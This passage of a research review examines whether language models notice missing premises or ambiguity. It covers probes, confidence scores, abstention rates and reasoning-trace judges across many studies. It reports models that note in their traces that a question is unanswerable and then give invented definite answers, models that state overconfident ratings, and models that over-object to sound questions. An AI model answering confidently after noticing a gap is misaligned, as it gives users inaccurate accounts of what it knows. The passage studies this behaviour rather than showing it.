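Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two self-assessment scores that later studies often use as baselines. For P(True), the model first proposes an answer, such as 540 metres. The researchers then show it the question with this answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made without seeing a proposed answer.

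To get P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They also tried asking the model for a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

P(IK) depended partly on whether the prompt contained the needed information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18%. The score rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, even though the training questions had come without any source material. P(IK) is closer to a probe result than to a model's reply, because the researchers trained the output and the whole model to produce this score. Like low answer confidence, a low P(IK)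 doesn't distinguish a question that lacks information from one that is just too hard.

Wagner's version of P(IK) needs no training. It is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether it can answer the question correctly. On SelfAware this gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. So a direct question can reveal information that answer confidence doesn't, at least in some models.

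SelfAware is an easy test, though, because the wording of its questions reveals so much about whether they can be answered. Wagner repeated the measurements on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, and added a premise check, which prompts the model to say whether the question rests on a false or mistaken premise.

| Signal | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
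|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| P(IK), as a yes-or-no prompt | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Direct premise check | Not reported | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The hidden-state figure falls partly because vocabulary helps a probe much less on CREPE. Spotting a false premise also takes knowledge of the subject, which small models often lack, and people can disagree about what a question presupposes. Probes trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining, so some of the signal carries over.

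Even so, the hidden-state probe did better than every outward signal in all five models. The premise check failed mainly because the models rated nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the prompts had none, but it shows that the hidden states contained information that asking the models directly didn't fully retrieve.

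### Telling a model to object

One remedy for models that approve too much is to tell them to look for problems. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly objected to a false premise. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, similarly found no outright refusals in samples of 50 impossible maths or code questions, although hidden states separated such questions from possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.94.

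Wagner then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, which made both models object much more often. Llama was only slightly selective, objecting to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. In one objection to a sound question, it claimed that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections were no evidence that a premise was false.

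A probe can help the model object somewhat more selectively. Wagner used the instruction only on the 35% of questions that the hidden-state probe rated most suspect. Llama then objected to 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. When the same share of questions was chosen at random, the rates were 26% and 20%.

Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision, the share of objections that are justified, but the reported rates imply a smaller gain. With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, precision rises from 0.74/(0.74 + 0.57), or 56%, to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.14), or 75%. In CREPE's full test set, where only a quarter of the questions have a false premise, the same rates would raise precision from 30% to 50%. But the share of false premises that go unchallenged also rises, from 26% to 58%.

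Better detection may not improve task success. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should ask for clarification in their piece-by-piece conversations. Task success was within 0.08 of the level reached when the true labels determined when to ask, but across four models the method did not reliably beat letting them reply as usual. Most of the remaining shortfall came from how the models used the clarifications they received.

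Telling a model to watch for gaps works much better when the gap is in material it can read. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material cut this to zero without making it hold back on covered parts. Llama-3.1-8B, which challenged 57% of Wagner's sound questions, went from 90% to 6% and wrongly held back on 7% of covered parts. The difference therefore seems to come from the task, since a model can find a gap in a passage by reading it but can't find a false premise that way. James's missing sprint length is more like a gap in a passage, so the 57% figure is probably too pessimistic for problems like his.

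### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) makes the best-known claim that models recognise a problem without acting on it. Su and Cardie took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from Google queries. Annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous and the other 425 as clear. "Who was the president?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate prompt, judged whether each was ambiguous.

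Eight of the ten models recognised between 60 and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly. In their ordinary replies, no model asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them, and the six OpenAI models did so for under 1%. The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given retrieved Wikipedia passages.

But the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones. For a yes-or-no verdict, with ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. For GPT-4o that is (0.803 + 0.381)/2, or about 0.59, and across all ten models it ranges from 0.51 to 0.62. GPT-4 rarely called a question ambiguous. It recognised 15% of the ambiguous questions and 94% of the clear ones, and was no better at telling them apart.

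GPT-4o still called 65% of questions ambiguous after annotators had rewritten them to add the missing detail. Annotators may have overlooked a second reading in some of these questions, but hardly in most. High recognition rates therefore largely reflect a tendency to answer "ambiguous" once a prompt has raised the possibility. The better models do recognize some ambiguity, but much less than a rate of 80% suggests.

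The behavioural half of the result also has weaknesses. Su and Cardie's prompt asked the models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one model that asked them about 5% of the time, did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones. The judge model's labels are also slightly inconsistent. For clear questions, it recorded GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the time and never refusing or asking anything, but marked only 93.4% of the replies as plain answers. This six-point inconsistency doesn't undermine the finding that clarifying questions are rare, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

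The ten models date from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and none is a reasoning model. Newer models vary more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which tested agents on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer sessions successfully (3% compared with 11%). *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions about ambiguous programming requests than the task needed, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with its reasoning mode on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents given underspecified requests most often failed to notice that details were missing, and those that did notice usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

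A more recent model, GPT-6 Sol, took a medical multiple-choice test that included 162 unanswerable questions, 100 of them about an organ that doesn't exist. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 8.6% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning and 4.3% without. With reasoning, it got 94.6% of the answerable questions right. The prompt didn't warn that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study, such warnings raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to between 44 and 52%, so GPT-6 Sol's low rate without a warning doesn't show that it can't recognise these questions.

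### Hedges and stated assumptions

A model that doesn't ask for missing information could still warn the user by writing that James "probably" runs 540 metres, or that it is assuming 60-metre sprints. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, checked how often models do this without being prompted to. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

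The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and 1.7% of the complete ones, so when they asked, they nearly always had a reason to. This is far more selective than the behaviour Su and Cardie observed, probably because a reference to "this chief" when no chief has been mentioned is a more obvious gap than a second possible reading.

The models answered in the remaining 471 cases, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Sadi and colleagues counted these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed a few. The answers to incomplete questions were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39% for complete ones. Nearly half the guesses were right, which suggests that some of the shortened questions still pointed towards one answer.

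Hedges such as "I think" or "might" were only slightly more common when the question was incomplete. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27% of the time for incomplete questions and 22% for complete ones. For correct answers, the figures were 16% and 8%. Weighting these figures by the error rates gives overall hedging rates of about 22% for incomplete questions and 14% for complete ones. The level of hedging separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Whether an answer contains a hedge is therefore poor evidence of whether the question was complete.

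The scoring needs some caution because the two raters counted many clarification requests as wrong answers, and the researchers later relabelled 247 replies with AI assistance. They also classed "likely" with plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged contained a mild qualification.

### Stated confidence

Models can also give a number for their confidence when asked, but it can differ sharply from their wording. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, without a reasoning trace, on 300 small underdetermined puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The researchers also included 150 puzzles with enough information to settle the answer, as this one would have if it also ruled out the red box.

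The model had to express its certainty in three ways. When it completed a sentence about the pencil, it wrongly wrote something like "is" instead of "might be" in 14% of the underdetermined puzzles. When it could say "I don't know", it gave a definite answer in 27%. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80%. On the complete puzzles, it expressed certainty consistently in all three formats. The rating prompt may have added to the problem, because the model had to rate its confidence without first writing an answer.

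Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened 20 internal features that they had linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 wording errors and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. The features evidently influenced whether the model wrote "is" or "might be" much more than they influenced its numerical confidence ratings.

Some models state lower confidence when a question is missing something. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's stated confidence by about 4.8 points, roughly the difference in confidence between its correct and incorrect answers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time,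 but its average stated confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. The other four models stayed at 0.86 or above. These questions still had an answer that wasn't listed, so the drop may show that GPT-5 found no option that fitted well.

There is also doubt about what the number measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models first answered a question and stated their confidence. A later prompt showed them their answer and had them choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the stated confidence predicted the two outcomes:

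gap = AUROC(later decision) − AUROC(correctness)

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This was true in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four benchmarks, with a median gap of 0.16.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below some cutoff, the estimate will predict that decision almost perfectly, however inaccurate the estimate is. Kumaran tested this in four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that answer-token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The test is less convincing for reasoning models because the trace has usually made one option nearly certain before they write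 the answer, so the token probabilities provide little information.

Hidden states showed the same pattern in Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model answered, and before it received the prompt about abstaining, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53.

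All of Kumaran's questions had answers, so applying the result to questions with missing premises is an inference. If it does apply, a stated confidence of 95% in "540 metres" is better evidence that the model will keep that answer than that James's problem determines it. Much of the model's readiness to commit appeared only after it had answered, so it might reply differently if questioned earlier, even midway through its trace.

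## How often and how early reasoning traces mention missing information

A reasoning model may write, a few lines into its trace, that the problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, and still answer with a definite number for James's weekly distance. Researchers have to score many long traces to measure how common such remarks are, and the results depend heavily on the scoring method.

### Scoring a trace

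Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps at blank lines. GPT-4o then labeled each step "yes" if it expressed doubt about whether the answer depends on some unspecified condition, and "no" otherwise. The suspicion rate is the share of traces with at least one yes. The position of the first yes shows how early the doubt appears.

One of their examples is a problem that asks for the original price of last year's best-selling book, given only that Kyle bought it for $19.50. In the first paragraph of its trace, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes that the problem doesn't explicitly mention a discount. The second paragraph includes a statement that no percentage is given and a question about how anyone could calculate the price without one. The first suspicion therefore comes at step 1 or 2, depending on how the judge reads the opening remark. The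 more than 30 paragraphs that follow don't affect the score.

The judge receives each paragraph without the question, so it can detect expressions of doubt but can't check whether anything is missing. Its verdicts were also unstable. Fan and colleagues ran it three times and combined the results, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

### Early and repeated doubt in mathematics

They measured suspicion in four open models on school problems with one premise removed, and counted steps and certain words for both these problems and the complete originals. The models were R1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (a smaller model trained on R1's output), QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, and s1.1-32B (a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for reasoning).

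| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen | QwQ | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a suspicion (incomplete problems) | 95.5% | 83.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| First suspicious step, on average | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Steps: incomplete / complete | 54.2 / 21.2 | 54.9 / 12.7 | 97.9 / 39.2 | 79.9 / 29.0 |
| "Perhaps", "maybe" or "might": incomplete / complete | 44.7 / 4.3 | 38.4 / 0.4 | 94.1 / 12.4 | 84.8 / 7.8 |
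| "Wait": incomplete / complete | 14.4 / 3.5 | 19.7 / 0.4 | 19.4 / 6.4 | 21.9 / 6.0 |
| "Alternatively": incomplete / complete | 16.9 / 1.7 | 11.5 / 0.1 | 47.0 / 6.7 | 42.0 / 4.0 |

R1 voiced a suspicion that information was missing in nearly every trace, on average at step 2 of about 54, but abstained on only 16.5% of the problems. The distilled model abstained on 24.6% and s1.1 on 16.0%. The gap was wider on the formulas with undefined variables, where QwQ voiced suspicion on all of them and abstained on none, partly because the scoring rule counts a formula with variables as an answer.

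Removing a premise also made the responses much longer. R1's grew from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens, and the distilled model's from 519 to 2,302. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens either way and abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems. OpenAI's o1 was an exception among the reasoning models because it abstained on 55.7% of these problems, more than any other model tested on them, though its responses also grew, from 348 to 838 tokens.

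Longer traces contain more of every word, so raw counts exaggerate the change, and counts per step are a fairer measure. R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 0.2 times per step on complete problems and 0.8 times on incomplete ones, so its writing became more tentative. Its use of "wait" rose only from 0.17 to 0.27 per step, and QwQ's from 0.16 to 0.20. In those two models "wait" is largely stylistic, and a long trace full of it is weak evidence that the model has noticed missing information. This doesn't apply to the distilled model, which hardly ever wrote "wait" on complete problems.

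Much of the extra text is repetitive. Fan and colleagues used a standard score, with a maximum of 1, to measure how similar in meaning the steps of long s1.1 responses were. Average similarity was only slightly higher on incomplete problems (0.50) than on complete ones (0.45), but it varied far less across the response. The model seems to have repeated the same few thoughts instead of working through the stages of a solution.

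Reasoning traces aren't always longer when a problem is missing information. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports longer traces for problems with missing premises, but when the goal was missing, models that failed to ask about it produced shorter traces than for complete problems. They apparently invented a goal that they could reach quickly. A monitor that treated unusually long traces as a sign of missing information would miss these cases.

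### How people compare

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a stricter definition to locate the first mention of missing information. They split traces into sentences and had a Qwen3 model judge each one. A sentence counted only if it stated that some input, rule or value was missing or unknown, or that the problem was too ambiguous to solve. They excluded general hedging, being stuck, planning to check for gaps, and making an assumption without saying that the information was absent.

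By this standard, the models needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify the gap. The traces of the four models that the researchers later fine-tuned averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, so a quarter is roughly 315 tokens. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that doubt comes early, though it is much later than step 2 of 54. Fan and colleagues' figure is better evidence of unprompted recognition because they gave their models only the question. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned their models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they saw that it was.

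A person who notices that James's problem lacks the sprint length has little reason to keep calculating. To see whether people do stop, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 participants online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each answered six questions drawn from a pool of 24, half of them mathematical and half common-sense. Participants saw an answerable and an unanswerable example beforehand, and they earned a small bonus for telling the two kinds apart.

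People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent almost the same time on both kinds. Among the mathematics questions, difficulty did not affect the time people spent on unanswerable problems, but hard answerable problems took roughly 40% longer than unanswerable ones. This would be expected if people stop calculating once they notice that information is missing.

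The average difference in people's times was about 3%, but the uncertainty extends to roughly 15 to 20% in either direction. The four models' traces were 20% longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones (1,261 tokens against 1,055), so people and models were not very far apart within this study. The traces Fan and colleagues measured grew much more, to between two and four times as many steps. The instruction to stop early may explain part of that difference. Time is also an indirect measure of human reasoning, since it includes reading and typing.

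People and models also seemed to fill gaps differently when they answered a question they should have declined. A person asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country. The models more often estimated a missing number, such as the typical number of students on a campus. Tsvilodub and colleagues base this on a limited reading of traces, so it is more a suggestion for further study than a finding.

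### What a high suspicion rate proves

R1's suspicion rate of 95.5% indicates near-perfect recognition only if R1 rarely voices suspicion when nothing is missing. Fan and colleagues don't report how often it does, even though they had the complete version of every school problem. The signal's AUROC would be 0.93 if R1 voiced suspicion on 10% of complete problems, but only 0.65 at 66%. A high rate is plausible, since GPT-4o called most clear questions ambiguous when Su and Cardie asked it directly.

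R1's reasoning traces contain tentative language even on complete problems, with about four words such as "maybe" in each trace. But R1 abstained on only 0.2% of these problems, so this language almost never led to an abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. AbstentionBench normally scores only a model's final answer, but in one experiment they also showed the judge the reasoning traces of s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The judge then found more expressions of uncertainty on questions that called for abstention, which raised recall (the share of such questions it flagged). But precision (the share of flagged responses that belonged to such questions) fell, so the judge must also have flagged more responses to answerable questions. Precision fell most for models like s1.1, whose developers trained them to write "Wait" and criticise their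 own work at length.

It is hard to say how much of that fall in precision comes from the traces and how much from the judge. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and its instructions treated high uncertainty in general as a sign of abstention. A trace containing "wait, let me recheck that multiplication" could therefore count. The judge agreed with people on 88% of responses in a validation test, but those responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. On the other hand, precision fell even though the judge's prompt included a label for whether each question called for abstention, which should have helped it avoid false alarms. The prompt also warned that labels could be wrong.

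### How judge errors add up

Scoring a trace by its first suspicious step makes even small errors serious, because a single wrong yes is enough. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of ordinary steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a trace of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose f, the judge's chance of wrongly flagging a step, is 5%. A trace of 21 steps, R1's average on complete problems, would then have a 66% chance of at least one false flag. At 54 steps, its average on incomplete problems, the chance would be 94%, close to the observed rate of 95.5%. The judge could therefore produce nearly all of the observed rate even if no trace expressed doubt, because removing a premise makes traces longer.

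The position of the first suspicion is evidence against this explanation. If false flags were spread evenly through 54 steps, the first would come at about step 16 on average, but R1's came at step 2. Something in the opening steps must reliably cause the judge to flag them. The model may well be recognizing that information is missing, as in the trace about Kyle's book. But a model usually begins by restating the question and listing what it has been given, and a judge that isn't given the question might mistake some of this for doubt. Running the same judge on the complete problems would show whether it does.

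*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a classifier that marks sentences expressing doubt about the earlier reasoning. On 400 test sentences, it was 93.75% accurate, caught 99.5% of the doubtful ones, and had a precision of 89%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24 of the 200 ordinary sentences, or 12%, so an error rate of 5% isn't especially pessimistic. At a 12% rate, 93% of 21-sentence traces would contain a false flag. The classifier was as consistent with people as people were with each other, so it is useful for estimating how much doubt a set of traces contains, but it makes too many false flags to be a good way of deciding whether a particular long trace contains any.

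The same problem affects the estimate that traces mention a gap within their first quarter. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked their judge against more than 700 sentences that one of them labelled by hand. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't, was 0.87. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, it would wrongly flag 13% of ordinary sentences, and the first false flag would come at about the eighth sentence on average. Some traces would therefore seem to mention the gap earlier than they did.

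A judge can also miss an omission, and how often it does depends heavily on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice a missing premise in a chain of reasoning about an image, which is a different task from spotting doubt. With a general prompt, the models caught 31% of the omissions. With a prompt that listed the possible types of error, they caught 79%. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Overall, this prompt made the models worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.70.

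### Passing doubts, named gaps and settled conclusions

Studies also differ in what they count as recognising a gap. When James's problem omits the sprint length, a trace might contain a passing doubt ("maybe I'm missing something"), a statement that the sprint length is missing, or a conclusion that the weekly distance can't be worked out from what is given.

Only naming the missing premise or reaching a settled conclusion about the gap clearly counts as detection. A model can write a passing doubt about almost any problem, but it is unlikely to name the right premise by accident, and a reader can check that premise against the one the researchers removed. A settled conclusion goes further because the model states what the gap means for the answer.

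Fan and colleagues used a prompt about doubt, so a passing doubt about an unstated condition may be enough for a yes. Gu and colleagues used a judge to decide whether the trace recognised that information was missing, and they checked the judge against human annotation. After they trained two reasoning models with rewards for abstaining, detection rates rose to 77.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 64.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These rates are still below the 83 to 100% that Fan and colleagues found in models without such training. The stricter definition may be only part of the reason, because the models and questions also differ.

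Figures for failed responses differ even more. Only 4.5% of R1's traces expressed no suspicion that information was missing, yet R1 failed to abstain on 83.5% of problems, so at least about 95% of its failures included some suspicion. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, only about 20% of failures on problems with missing premises had a trace that recognised the need to ask for information. Recognising that need takes more than suspicion, because the model has to both notice the gap and conclude that it should ask. The two results can both hold if most failing traces contain some doubt but few get as far as deciding to ask.

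*TRAPSBench* (2026) found similarly low rates with questions about videos that don't show what the question asks about. The researchers took about 100 wrongly answered questions per model and checked the reasoning models' traces for doubt that the final answer left out. The highest rate was 24%, for a Qwen model. Across the models tested, 87 to 99% of the wrong answers described things that weren't in the video. The judge's labels matched human labels 93.1% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, so judge error is unlikely to explain the low rate. A model has no reason to express doubt if it believes it saw the missing evidence, which is an easier mistake to make than overlooking a missing number in a written problem.

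Liu and colleagues interrupted traces to test how settled the doubts were. They used 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM, the set of edited competition problems, and examined responses in which five models had failed to abstain. Some responses ended in an invented answer. Others used up their 10,000-token budget without reaching a conclusion, a failure that Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation. One such trace, for a problem that uses an undefined operation, mentions that information may be lacking, then turns to whether the operation is associative, and keeps returning to the same sentence of the problem.

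At each "wait" or paragraph break, the researchers made the model answer immediately. This could produce a correct abstention in more than half of the fixation cases and in a smaller but notable share of the cases with invented answers, and larger models did better. At the same points, the researchers also asked why the question was unanswerable, and the models could often explain correctly what was wrong with it. This second test is weaker because the prompt told the models that the question was unanswerable.

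When interrupted, the models answered "I don't know" less often and with less confidence in traces that went on to fail than in traces that ended in abstention. A suspicion rate doesn't show this difference, because it counts a trace with one passing doubt the same as a trace that returns to the missing information at every step.

A model may conclude that a question can't be answered and later answer it anyway. By the sixth paragraph of its trace about Kyle's book, R1 writes that there is no way to calculate the original price from the information given, but it ends by assuming a 25% discount and answering $26.

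### Research agents that never mention the gap

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from open models, whose traces researchers can read in full. There is less evidence on the strongest models. Gu and colleagues found that what they call frontier models, both open and closed, abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of underspecified questions, but these figures don't measure how often the traces mentioned the missing information.

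*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study from October 2026, includes a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, on a very different task. It covers deep research agents, which run a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report. The researchers made research questions less specific in ways they had seen from real users. They dropped limits such as a place or period, replaced technical terms with vague ones, or removed preferences about the answer. In the fully underspecified versions, they made every one of these changes that applied.

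They then sorted the agents' behaviour into three categories, using both the recorded reasoning and the final report. An agent could ask the user for clarification, state an assumption and proceed, or proceed with no sign of having noticed. GPT-5.4 mini did the sorting and agreed closely with human labels on 192 responses (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For the fully underspecified questions, the shares were:

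| Agent | Question set | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
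| | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

In nearly every setting, the models most often proceeded unaware that information was missing. The exception was DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, which stated an assumption slightly more often than it proceeded unaware when questions were fully underspecified or lacked technical terms. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than the other models did, and on ResearchQA it asked more often than it stated an assumption.

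These rates are almost the reverse of the suspicion rates in mathematics, and the kind of information missing probably explains much of the difference. The calculation for James can't produce a number without the sprint length, whereas a research question can still look complete with a detail removed. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. After the mention of tonsillectomy was removed, it was still a sensible question about the drug, and nothing in it showed that the user had a particular operation in mind. DR Tulu answered it mainly for people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

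The label "unaware" therefore covers different situations. Some of the shortened questions may have been clear enough to answer sensibly, so failing to mention missing information wasn't necessarily a mistake. Consistent with this, in three of the four kinds of underspecification, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness. Stating an assumption is unlikely to have caused the extra loss. The researchers suggest that agents noticed the more serious gaps and missed the milder ones. If so, a mention of missing information would be a sign that the gap matters.

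But the study doesn't report how often the agents stated assumptions or asked for clarification when given the complete questions. Open-ended research questions leave many choices to the writer even when no details are missing, so some stated assumptions would be reasonable there too. Without those rates, we can't compare the 51% of DR Tulu's reports that stated an assumption with how often it does so on complete questions. R1's 95.5% lacks the same baseline.

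## From a doubt in the trace to a definite final answer

A model that answers "540 metres" when the question doesn't give the sprint length may have written down a doubt in its trace and then dropped it, or it may never have written one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to score both the trace and the final answer of each response.

### Counting lost doubts

Gu and colleagues use three rates for underdetermined questions. The detection rate is the share of questions for which the trace explicitly recognises that a condition is missing or ambiguous. The overall abstention rate is the share for which the final answer abstains. Abstention at detection is the share of detections that end in abstention:

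A@D = |{i : Detect(yᵢ) = 1 and Abstain(yᵢ) = 1}| / |{i : Detect(yᵢ) = 1}|

Here yᵢ is the model's response to question i, and the bars again mean the number of members. In their main results, Gu and colleagues estimated this rate by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate. This works only if every abstention comes with a detection. Five annotators checked 200 randomly chosen abstentions, and all 200 mentioned the missing condition. If even 1.5% of abstentions lacked a detection, a random sample of 200 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time, so the estimate is safe to use.

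Before any extra training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a detection rate of 45.3% and an overall abstention rate of 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking the rates were 52.9% and 21.1%. Out of 1,000 underdetermined questions, that gives:

| Outcome | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the gap and abstained | 186 | 211 |
| Detected the gap but answered | 267 | 318 |
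| Answered without detecting the gap | 547 | 471 |
| Abstention at detection | 41% | 40% |

The DeepSeek model gave 814 unsupported answers, and in 267 of these cases (33%) it had first written in its trace that the question was underdetermined. For Qwen3, the share was 318 of 789 (40%). So for both models, a minority of these failures involved noting the problem and then answering anyway. Even if the DeepSeek model had withheld an answer every time it noted the problem, it would still have answered 547 of the 1,000 questions.

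Errors by the language model that scored detection don't change this result much. Its labels agreed with human labels on 95.67% of 300 responses, which implies about 43 wrong labels per 1,000. If every error went in the same direction, the share of the DeepSeek model's unsupported answers that followed a detection would be between 28% and 38%, depending on which direction.

### Why detection looks rarer here

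These detection rates are far below the 83 to 100% of traces in which Fan and colleagues found suspicion. The closest comparison is between two distilled DeepSeek models. Fan and colleagues found suspicion in 83.3% of traces from a 32-billion-parameter model, which abstained on 24.6% of problems. The 14-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues tested detected 45.3% of gaps and abstained on 18.6% of questions. The detection rates differ by 38 points but the abstention rates by only 6, which suggests that much of the difference in detection comes from what the judges counted.

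Gu and colleagues gave their judge the question, told it that necessary information was missing, and asked for one verdict per response on whether the model had detected the missing conditions. A passing doubt is less likely to satisfy this judge than Fan and colleagues', which needed only one suspicious paragraph. If many of the suspicions Fan and colleagues counted were passing doubts, a smaller share of their suspicious traces should have ended in abstention. The figures fit this, at about 30% (24.6/83.3) for Fan and colleagues and 41% for Gu and colleagues' model.

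The questions also differ. Fan and colleagues' figures come from school mathematics. Gu and colleagues used mathematics problems that lack a premise, along with four parts of AbstentionBench that cover history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. Some of these gaps are easy to fill without noticing. One multiple-choice question asks for the probability that three points are all less than a circle's radius apart, but doesn't specify how the points were chosen or how to measure the distances. It resembles a standard contest problem, and a model without the extra training assumed the usual setup and started calculating.

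Response lengths also suggest that many of the responses Gu and colleagues collected were ordinary attempts at a solution. Qwen3's responses were only 7% longer on underdetermined questions than on complete ones, and the DeepSeek model's were 54% longer. In Fan and colleagues' school problems, by contrast, removing a premise multiplied the number of steps by two to four. Gu and colleagues report only combined rates, so how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the judge can only be inferred.

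### Traces that never reach an answer

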